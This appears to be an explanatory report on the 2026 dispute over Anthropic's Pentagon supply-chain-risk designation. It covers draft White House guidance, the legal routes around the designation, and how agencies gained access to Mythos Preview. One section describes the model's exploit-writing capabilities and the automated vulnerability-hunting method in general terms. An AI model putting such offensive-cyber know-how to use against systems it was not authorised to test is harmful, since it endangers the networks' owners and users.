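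Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating directly with Anthropic over the terms on which agencies might join the organizations testing Mythos Preview. Two sources said agencies could get access within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. An administration official said Anthropic was making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. A second official accused Anthropic of using its warnings about the model as "fear tactics" to find friends in government, but conceded that this was working.

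On Friday, 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced six weeks earlier that Treasury was dropping Anthropic, joined them. His department now wanted to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone to Wiles because of all the complaints and "drama", and that she was to hear Amodei out and begin to plan a way forward.

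Another source said that before the meeting, both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. The next steps were to be about how other departments would work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview. This fits the draft guidance that Axios described eleven days later, and it suggests that the White House had the fairly modest aim of giving civilian agencies what they wanted without first getting Hegseth and Amodei to agree.

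After the White House chief of staff met with Anthropic's CEO, the White House called the introductory meeting "productive and constructive," and Anthropic also called it productive. Neither announced an agreement. An official had told reporters beforehand that any new technology would need a period of technical evaluation before the government used it, according to AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

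Trump seemed to know little about the meeting that day. When asked about it, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). On Tuesday, 21 April, he told CNBC that his officials had had "very good talks" with Anthropic, that "they're shaping up", and that they could be "of great use". Asked whether a deal with the Pentagon was coming, he said, "It's possible", as reported in Internazionale's *Trump says Anthropic is ‘shaping up,’ open to deal with Pentagon* (2026). He did not withdraw his February order, but an official drafting guidance that week could reasonably have taken the interview as permission to continue.

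### The case that it could calm the dispute

Several administration officials wanted to end the dispute, some since before Mythos Preview existed. Vice President JD Vance, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, were among those trying to ease tensions before the February deadline, according to the Bloomberg story in ThePrint. In April, multiple sources told Axios that officials outside the Pentagon thought the fight had been counterproductive.

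Agency demand also favored allowing the use of Anthropic's models. One official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. The official cited the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has no stake in the argument over weapons. The claim about every agency is an exaggeration if taken literally, since nobody had polled them, but the queries to OMB and Treasury's interest support the general point that demand was broad.

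Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law at George Washington University, gave Axios a reason why such a split was likely. When one agency makes policy through its own contract negotiations, she said, its terms can become the whole administration's policy. Other agencies then look for "carve-outs" because they do not want a failed Pentagon negotiation to bind them. On this view, the draft guidance was a fairly ordinary response, even though the dispute was unusual.

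Some at the Pentagon and at Anthropic also expected the department to lift the designation eventually, according to Axios. Guidance for the rest of the government might have made that easier, because the Pentagon could have let the matter fade without publicly admitting a mistake. Some officials hoped that the national security memorandum would provide similar "political cover". Its call for several AI vendors would let the Pentagon say it had dealt with the danger of depending on Anthropic, while keeping Claude alongside models from others such as Google and xAI.

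A senior White House official rejected that reading, telling Bloomberg that the memorandum was not meant to create an off-ramp. The official said the purpose of bringing in other vendors was to have replacements ready "when" Anthropic's technology came out of government systems. Asked to clarify the White House position on Anthropic, the official pointed to Trump's February post. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and a policy of using several vendors would be consistent with either replacing Anthropic or bringing it back. But the official's answer is hard to reconcile with a settled White House decision to bring it back.

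Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, supported bringing Anthropic back. He sits on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The week before the Axios report, he told reporters in Nashville that he did not think the supply-chain risk label was accurate. He was uncomfortable that the government was leaving part of the nation's capability unused.

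His seat on OpenAI's board does not obviously discredit him. The company stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion, so he was arguing against its short-term interest, although every AI company has a reason to oppose a penalty it might face next. He had also said much the same at a conference on 2 March, five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026), so his judgment about the designation did not depend on the new model. But he no longer held office, and his support is little indication of what the Pentagon would accept.

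### The case that it could not

The Pentagon's leaders showed no sign of softening in public. At a hearing on 30 April, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, raised the reported workaround with Hegseth and told him that the administration could not credibly call Anthropic a supply-chain risk while helping agencies get its technology. Hegseth answered that Anthropic would not agree to the Pentagon's terms, but did not address the workaround. He compared the company to Boeing selling airplanes to the military and then choosing whom the military could shoot at. He also called Amodei, without naming him, an "ideological lunatic", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript (2026).

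Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, was more cautious. On 1 May he told CNBC that the company remained a supply-chain risk but that Mythos Preview was a "separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Later that month he said the whole government had to look at what the model could do and use it to find and fix weaknesses. He still ruled out Anthropic as a supplier to his own department, saying "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor*.

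Michael's distinction left room for civilian agencies to use Mythos Preview, and even for some defensive use by the military. The Pentagon could accept such use without conceding anything in the dispute, because if finding software flaws was a separate matter, agencies' success with the model was no argument for lifting the designation. The position is still awkward, because Michael's March memo had warned that Anthropic could alter its models during military operations. The same distrust would be a reason not to use its model to search government networks for weaknesses.

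The Pentagon also had less need to compromise than in February, because by 7 May it had agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Michael presented these as a statement of support for the armed forces "for all lawful use cases" from the industry's biggest companies, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). An exception for Anthropic would have given the other eight companies a reason to ask for one too.

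Even without the designation, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate a new contract with Anthropic to get newer models. A source told Axios that the Pentagon was still using Claude under older terms that both sides considered too restrictive, and that it was not receiving the latest updates. Anthropic still insisted on the two restrictions, and the source thought the sides could end up back in the same contentious negotiations.

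OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes in classified settings, and both said their deals respected the same two limits that Anthropic wanted. So compromise wording was possible. But Anthropic had already rejected a proposed compromise in February, and a promise to obey the law would not have addressed Amodei's objection to lawful surveillance.

The White House was also starting a new dispute with Anthropic. Lowenkron and Anderson write in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that on 29 April, the day after the report, an administration official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 companies and organizations access to Mythos Preview. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work.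 Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint. This dispute was milder than the one with the Pentagon, and it arose because the government valued the model.

The draft guidance could probably have eased relations between Anthropic and the civilian agencies, which had little to dispute with the company because most of their work does not involve weapons. The surveillance restriction might still have caused trouble at Homeland Security or the Justice Department. The guidance was much less likely to settle the dispute with the Pentagon. Axios said it was unclear whether the steps under consideration would do so or only make it easier for other agencies to work with the company. Three weeks later the government was still defending the designation before the appeals court, and its lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic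 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### What never became public

Nobody published the text of the draft guidance, quoted a sentence from it, or reported its title, length or date. By contrast, enough of the May cybersecurity order leaked for Frazier and Rozenshtein to discuss it section by section.

The reports also don't specify which agencies the guidance covered. Axios and Nextgov/FCW referred only to "agencies", while Washington Technology later described drafts that would let "some agencies" use the model. It is least clear whether the guidance covered the Pentagon. Barbaccia had included it in his April email, but the White House and Anthropic had gone into the Wiles meeting intending to keep the Pentagon's dispute separate. If the guidance excluded the Pentagon, it mainly dealt with Trump's order.

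No report described the conditions for using the model. Barbaccia's modified version and the technical evaluation mentioned before the Wiles meeting are the best clues, but both predate the reporting on the draft, and nobody has said that either was in it. It is also unknown whether agencies would have been limited to using Mythos Preview to search for software flaws, or whether they would have had to demand "all lawful uses" in their contracts, as the Pentagon did.

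Neither outlet named a statute that would authorize the guidance or said whether Trump, OMB or ONCD would issue it. "Get around" could have meant telling civilian agencies that the Pentagon's finding did not bind them, withdrawing the president's order, creating an exception for cybersecurity work, or directing Hegseth to change the designation.

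## The legal means of permitting use despite a designation

Axios reported one possible legal step in the draft guidance, reversing an OMB directive. No outlet reported what else officials were relying on. An administration has at least five ways to let agencies use a designated vendor, and they differ in who has to act and whom they help. Only the last column of the table comes from reporting on the draft, and the rest is legal analysis based on the two statutes and the government's purchasing rules.

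| Route | Who must act | Legal basis | Whom it could help | Reported as part of the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the presidential directive and any OMB instruction | The president; OMB for its own instruction | The president's general authority over agencies | Civilian agencies | Yes, as a possibility, for the OMB instruction |
| Revoke or narrow the designation | Hegseth or a senior delegate | 41 U.S.C. 4713(b), (c) and (f); 10 U.S.C. 3252(b) | Pentagon components and their contractors | No |
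| Exempt particular uses | The Pentagon's chief information officer | Her own removal memo, since neither statute has a waiver clause | Pentagon components | No |
| Read the designation narrowly | Agency lawyers and contracting officers | Definitions in 4713(k) and 3252(d) | Contractors and some Pentagon offices | No |
| Test a model without buying it | The agency and Anthropic | Both statutes cover only procurements | Civilian agencies; Pentagon components with permission | Unclear |

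### Withdrawing the president's order

Trump gave his order in a social media post and cited no statute, so he could have canceled it in another post without following any statutory procedure. OMB could also have withdrawn its own instruction, if it ever issued one. But while the president's order stood, OMB guidance permitting Claude would have contradicted it, so he would have had to approve the guidance.

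Agencies outside the March injunction, such as Interior and Labor, would have gained the most from withdrawal, which would have ended the ban for them. The seventeen agencies under the injunction would have relied on the president's permission instead of a temporary court order. No agency would have had to buy anything.

Each civilian agency would then have had to decide how to treat the Pentagon's finding. Under 41 U.S.C. §1326, the head of each executive agency is responsible for assessing the supply-chain risk of the technology it buys and uses, and for "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring that risk". Because the statute allows agencies to accept risk, the energy secretary, for example, could have read Hegseth's finding, decided that the danger was tolerable for work on the power grid, and bought Claude anyway. This is probably the firmest legal basis for what Axios called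 getting around the designation.

A Pentagon office could not easily have escaped the designation by sending funds to GSA and asking it to buy Claude. When one agency buys on behalf of another, the agency supplying the money must assess the risk unless the two have agreed otherwise.

### Changing the Pentagon's finding

Neither statute has a revocation clause, but both leave the decision with the official who made it. Section 4713 gave Hegseth several openings, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks in the procurement*:

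- A determination must state its scope. Hegseth could have replaced his with one covering a smaller class of purchases, for example by leaving out tools that search for software flaws.
- Because he used the urgent procedure, he had to hear from Anthropic afterwards, promptly consider what it submitted, and make "any appropriate modifications".
- He had to review the determination every year and amend any exclusions as appropriate. The first review was not due until March 2027, but he could have held it early.

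In late April the second option was the most natural, since the law already required an annual review. Hegseth would have had to notify Congress of any modification but did not need its approval. He could also have delegated the review to an official no lower than one level below the deputy secretary, which at the Pentagon means an under secretary.

Section 3252 does not provide for annual reviews or modifications. Still, the power to make a finding under the section would ordinarily include the power to withdraw it. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can make their own findings under Section 3252, but the section does not let them cancel Hegseth's.

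Hegseth could also have withdrawn the designation for failing to follow the department's own rules, without saying that he now trusted Anthropic. Those rules require the acquisition and information chiefs to jointly recommend a designation, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress removed these steps from Section 3252 in December 2024, but the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July text of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, still includes them at 240.271, formerly 239.73. The law firm Fluet, in an article published by Chambers (2026), noted that the risk assessment came from Michael, who had led the contract talks, and not from the intelligence under secretary.

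Revoking the designation was the only route that would clearly have let Anthropic work as a Pentagon subcontractor again. It would not have produced a contract, because Hegseth's January memo still required "any lawful use" terms.

### Waivers and the Huawei comparison

The 2018 ban on Huawei equipment is a useful comparison because Congress wrote waivers into it. Section 889 of that year's defense authorization act bars agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with businesses that use the equipment.

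Section 889(d) allowed an agency head to give a business a one-time waiver that expired no later than two years after the ban took effect. The business had to justify the extra time, list the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The director of national intelligence could also grant waivers in the interest of national security.

A related Pentagon rule bans Huawei and ZTE equipment used for nuclear deterrence and homeland defense. Under the Department of War text, the secretary can waive the ban case by case, for a single one-year period. The secretary must certify to the congressional defense committees that safeguards are sufficient and that the department is removing the equipment.

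The Huawei waivers mostly gave businesses time to replace equipment they already had, and they required written reasons. The draft guidance would reportedly let agencies adopt new Anthropic models, so calling it a waiver in the Section 889 sense would be misleading.

Sections 3252 and 4713, the designation statutes, contain no waiver clause, probably because under them an agency head "may" exclude a supplier but does not have to. Section 889, by contrast, forbids purchases, so an agency needs permission to make an exception. On a strict reading of the designation statutes, the Pentagon could leave its finding in place and choose not to exclude Anthropic from a particular purchase. Contracting officers would still have wanted that choice in writing from Hegseth or a delegate, because the department was treating the designation as a general bar.

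Agencies can request waivers from orders issued through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency group that can recommend government-wide exclusions. The formal process is in *FAR Overhaul*, the current version of part 40 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. Under section 40.204-1(e), an agency can ask the official who issued an order to exempt the whole agency, certain purchases, or its activities until compliance becomes practicable. The agency must identify the product, give a "compelling justification" and describe how it would reduce the risk. A contracting officer who seeks a waiver cannot award the contract until receiving written approval.

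None of this applied to Anthropic, because Hegseth had not used the council. A government-wide exclusion would have been harsher, but it would have given agencies a standard way to appeal.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, included an exception in the March memo that ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News. A unit requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that exempted use could continue past the six-month phase-out, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

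This is fairly close to the Huawei model, but without the certification to Congress. It was available to Pentagon components but not to civilian agencies, which were never under Davies's authority. A contractor could benefit only if the Pentagon component it worked for made the request.

Davies issued a second memo on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained it and found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It also moved the removal deadline to 29 September. The department most likely wanted to keep removing Claude without relying on the suspended Section 3252 designation. Dropping the phrase also made exemptions slightly easier to defend, since an official granting one would no longer contradict the memo's description of the company.

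NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June, has a separate waiver clause.

### Reading the designation narrowly

Officials can sometimes permit a use by concluding that the designation never covered it. This doesn't require revoking the designation, but the lawyer or contracting officer who reaches that conclusion takes the blame if Hegseth disagrees.

Under Section 3252, the argument for permitting use depends on the type of computer system. The definition of a national security system leaves out routine business uses such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. A Pentagon personnel office could therefore use Claude on an ordinary unclassified network without falling under the designation. The exception would not apply if the office used a system that is always protected as classified, because the definition covers those systems separately.

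Contractors can also point out that the Department of War rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract" from their definition of information technology. This exclusion supports the government's concession in March about Claude Code, but the argument is weaker under Section 4713, which covers incidental technology.

Whether Section 4713 applies depends more on the kind of purchase. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic only in a "covered procurement", and a contract can qualify by containing a clause with requirements on supply-chain risk. The current FAR requires contracting officers to include a clause on security bans, 52.240-91, in all contracts. The government could argue that this makes nearly every technology contract a covered procurement. Anthropic could answer that the clause enforces a list of specific bans, on companies such as Huawei, Kaspersky and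 TikTok's owner, and that Section 4713 findings are not on the list. Anthropic's reading seems to fit better with a statute that Congress limited to certain purchases, although the government's reading is not frivolous.

Anthropic's narrow reading of the designation reassured customers but made it harder to persuade judges that the company needed emergency relief. Amodei had publicly said that the designation applied only to Claude used "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War", and that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected. In April, the D.C. Circuit cited his statement when it found the size of the company's losses unclear, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

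### Testing without a purchase

Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier only during a procurement. If Anthropic gives an agency trial access to Mythos Preview without a supply contract, there is no purchase from which to exclude the company. A low price would not have the same effect, because even GSA's $1 deal for Claude was a purchase.

For a civilian agency, the obstacle to a trial was again the president's order, which banned all "use" of Anthropic's technology, not just purchases. An agency protected by the injunction could go ahead, but it still had to assess the risk because the duty in Section 1326 covers use as well as acquisition.

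To run a trial, a Pentagon component also needed an exemption from Davies or some other permission from above, because she had ordered Anthropic's products off the department's systems, whether or not anyone had paid for them. In its article on the draft guidance, Axios reported that the Pentagon's National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, but did not say on what legal basis.

Contractors had the least trouble using the model. A company with Pentagon contracts could test the model on its own software through Project Glasswing because doing so did not make Anthropic its subcontractor.

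Trials suited the first few months of Mythos Preview, when agencies mainly wanted to find and fix flaws. They are a poor basis for permanent use, because an agency that builds a model into its daily work will eventually have to pay for it, and the purchasing rules will then apply.

### Whether OMB can overrule another department's finding

OMB could not have canceled the designation by issuing guidance, because neither statute gives it a role in the decision and a memo to agencies cannot amend a statute.

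OMB has a role in waiving some other purchasing bans. The president can waive a restriction on companies doing certain business in Sudan, and an agency that wants a waiver applies to OMB's procurement office, according to *FAR Overhaul*. That office consults the National Security Council and the State Department before making a recommendation. OMB has this role because Congress gave the president the power to waive the restriction, which the designation statutes do not do for their own restrictions.

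OMB has more indirect influence. It chairs the Federal Acquisition Security Council. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, that council recommends standards for how agencies should assess and reduce supply-chain risk. OMB's procurement office also sits on the FAR Council with the Pentagon, GSA and NASA. Section 4713 directs the FAR Council to write any rules needed to carry out the section. The current FAR part 40 adopts the section's definition of supply-chain risk but doesn't set out a procedure for using it. The FAR Council could add a procedure that includes a standard way to request exceptions.

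Amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation would have been too slow for agencies that wanted Mythos Preview within weeks, and it would have given the Pentagon a say in the wording. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposed in June to make the rewritten part 40 permanent. Agencies had already been using the new text through temporary departures from the old rules, but the public still had 30 days to comment before the council could prepare a final version.

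The best argument for White House control rests on the president's authority, not OMB's. Hegseth works for Trump, who can tell him to revoke the designation and dismiss him if he refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can personally make a decision that Congress assigned to a named official, but that would hardly have mattered here, because Hegseth could have signed the revocation himself. White House guidance could have announced such an instruction, but the Pentagon would still have had to carry it out.

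OMB could have told civilian agencies that Hegseth's finding did not bind them, withdrawn any of its own instructions, and set conditions for using the models. It could only make recommendations to the Pentagon.

### Policy made by contract

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, told Axios that agencies seek carve-outs to escape the Pentagon's failed negotiation, which she blamed on what she called "regulating by contract." Her account may explain why civilian agencies needed a carve-out even if the finding never bound them.

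Her account explains the agencies' motives well. Treasury and Energy had no dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, but they lost Claude because the Pentagon did. Her account needs a small legal correction, because Trump's order extended the Pentagon's dispute to everyone else, which a contract negotiation doesn't do by itself.

Tillipman's argument is also relevant to the use of Section 3252. Fluet's article in Chambers cites her writing on the limits of regulation by contract alongside Judge Lin's March ruling. In that ruling, Lin treated the section as a defense against covert sabotage, not as a means of enforcing the administration's preferences. A carve-out would have relieved the other agencies without changing how the Pentagon makes AI policy, so the next failed negotiation could have caused the same trouble.

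### Whether a carve-out weakens the claim of danger

If agencies saw the designation as the result of a failed negotiation, a court might too. Anthropic was already making a version of this argument in March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using the company.

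The government's reasonable answer to that was that abruptly removing software from military systems can also be dangerous, so a phase-out is compatible with the software posing a real risk. The Huawei waivers were based on the same reasoning, and few people took them as proof that the government trusted Huawei.

Adopting new models is harder to explain. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable hacking tool, and agencies wanted to use it on their own networks. One would expect a department that feared sabotage by the company to object to that use first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used this reasoning in August, when it listed the government's talks about using Mythos in sensitive settings among the conduct it found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

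A carve-out could also have weakened the government's case that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", a finding both statutes require. OMB was working on safeguards and a modified version of Mythos Preview for agencies. If those were good enough for Treasury, Anthropic could ask why the Pentagon had not tried something similar before designating the company.

The government's best reply is that risk depends on use. A model that searches for flaws on an isolated system, with staff checking the results, can do less harm than one that helps plan military operations. Congress also made each agency head responsible for that agency's own risk, so Treasury's decision to accept a risk does not prove that Hegseth was wrong to refuse it. An exception inside the Pentagon would have been more damaging to the government's case, because the same department would have vouched for the company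 while calling it a potential saboteur.

How much this inconsistency matters also depends on the legal claim. Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism, and the government's later cooperation with the company is useful evidence about whether the stated fear was sincere. It is less useful for deciding whether Hegseth had enough evidence on 3 March, before Mythos Preview was announced. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, when the government's interest in Mythos was already public, so the inconsistency did not defeat the designation in every court.

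## How agencies got or failed to get Mythos while they waited

Agencies wanted Mythos Preview immediately because they hoped to find weaknesses in their own software before foreign spies and criminals had a similar tool. But from April to early June, an agency's access depended mostly on whether someone senior had approved it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker needs a vulnerability (a mistake in the software) and an exploit (code that takes advantage of the mistake) to break into a system. Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities and write exploits, but the evidence of a leap in ability is much stronger for writing exploits.

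The British government's AI Security Institute ran independent tests in April and described them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

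Those challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many steps across many machines, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

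The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because no one was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside them, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

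A newer version of Mythos did better when the institute tested it in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, so the first scores probably understated how capable the partners' model was.

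Anthropic's own tests showed a larger jump. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws it found into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The company also runs its models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale. Two older models had each reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which means full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

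The method was simple enough for an ordinary agency office to copy. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then checked whether the flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

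Outsiders could not check most of this because Anthropic was withholding the details of unfixed flaws, which made up over 99% of the total. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Although Anthropic was paying the contractors, they had little reason to approve false reports, since the reports were going to the software's maintainers.

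Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, combined the public evidence from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The model may explain some of that rise, but Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already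 scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the practical gain was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

How much an agency missed by not having Mythos depended on what it needed the model for. An agency that wants to fix flaws in its own code mainly needs to find and sort them. On Epoch AI's reading, it could have done a fair amount of that with models it was already free to use, though its staff would have spent more time checking results. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks has a much more direct use for exploits.

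All these scores are now out of date. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did modestly better in June, and later models have gone further.

### The NSA and the approval from Wiles

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was one of the first agencies to use Mythos Preview, even though the Section 4713 designation covered it along with the rest of the Pentagon. Axios reported this a few days after Amodei met Wiles on 17 April, citing two sources, one of whom said that other parts of the department were also using the model. Anthropic had by then named only 12 of the roughly 40 organizations with access, and the NSA was one of those it had not named. It was unclear how the agency was using the model.

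The Pentagon soon became more open about using Mythos. On 12 May Michael said his department was deploying the model to find and patch flaws across the government, Mike Stone reported for Reuters. Reporters asked him that month why the Pentagon was using a tool from a company it considered a security risk. He called the work a "testing and evaluation period" and said Mythos was "a different product in some ways", according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026).

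A *New York Times* story gave a better explanation on 23 May. It also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Unnamed U.S. officials said Wiles had authorized the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation. They gave a shortage of computer chips as the reason.

Spy agencies run their classified AI on networks that never connect to the public internet, mostly in data centers operated by Amazon. The newest versions of ChatGPT need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which use a lot of electricity and need special liquid cooling, and the classified data centers did not have enough of them. Mythos Preview runs more efficiently on those chips but also works on the previous generation. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to address the shortage, but Congress had not yet agreed,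 and construction would take a long time even with the money. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA. As a result, the NSA had few frontier alternatives to Anthropic's models for top-secret work in the spring of 2026.

The officials' phrase "continue to use" implies that the NSA started using the model before Wiles approved it. The story gives no date or legal basis for the approval. Wiles has no role under Section 4713 or in granting exemptions, which only Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could do. A chip shortage that rules out the main competitor would have been a good argument for an exemption, but no report says that Davies granted one. Wiles may have settled the matter politically and left the Pentagon to find a formal basis for the decision.

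The government and Anthropic were also finalizing a classified contract for the NSA, according to the same officials. It left out the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had demanded in February, and it would keep the model away from Americans' data. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was therefore about to accept something close to one of the two restrictions he had punished Anthropic for. The agency gave up little, because the law already forbids it to gather intelligence inside the United States and limits what it may collect on Americans abroad. White House officials did not think intelligence agencies needed the "any lawful use" language.

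All of this comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not say which were wrong. Anthropic would not comment on classified work. Despite the approval, the NSA lost the successor model, Mythos 5, amid the export controls of June.

### Treasury, Commerce and CISA

Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security had patchier access to Anthropic's models than the NSA did, even though the March injunction protected these departments and left them freer, on paper, to use the models.

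Treasury was among the first to ask. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to have Mythos Preview within days, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, which relayed a 14 April Bloomberg story. Corcos had already told staff to prepare for attacks by powerful AI systems, and Bessent had called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the model. Treasury was still negotiating later that month. At Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates new models for the government, was reportedly testing Mythos Preview. Those tests let the government learn what the model could do, which is different from letting Commerce's technology staff use it to scan their own systems.

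One strange omission was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps protect civilian agencies, power plants, banks and other essential services from hackers. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but two sources told Axios in April that the agency was not among the organizations with access. Nobody explained why. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration, which was proposing to cut up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that his resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get the model.

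According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to members of the House Homeland Security Committee at a closed briefing on 13 May, and some of them asked where CISA stood and what effect the designation was having. A committee aide said afterwards that civilian cyber defenders needed access to the best American models.

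By June the White House was considering a larger role for CISA. Three sources, including a White House official, described talks about having it scan other agencies' networks with Mythos, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). The idea makes sense because one trained team could serve departments that lack the staff to run such a model, and fewer people would handle a dangerous tool. On 11 June the White House official said CISA's access was "imminent". On 17 June a U.S. official and a second person said the agency had received full access to Mythos Preview about a week earlier, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CISA therefore seems to have got access at about the time of the White House official's statement, some nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

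Even then, the official said, ONCD had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use it. By early July a CISA team was still scanning government code with a Mythos model despite this, and two people familiar with the work said it had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Reuters could not find out how serious they were.

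### What the chief information officers complained about

Most civilian agencies were waiting on ONCD, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was negotiating for broader civilian access. Nextgov/FCW published *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* on 10 June, six weeks after the first report of the draft guidance. In it, five anonymous sources said that many chief information officers, who run agencies' computer systems, felt ONCD had not told them enough about how to get or use Mythos Preview. Some wanted instructions for scanning their networks, and others wanted to know why they had no access.

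The harshest critic described "tremendous frustration" and said that ONCD had largely stopped technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models, while spending much of its energy on meetings with industry. Officials could see private companies using the models, this person said, but many chief information officers "are arbitrarily blocked", and there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. A second person said, "Nobody briefed us on [Mythos]", and blamed "zero communication" from ONCD.

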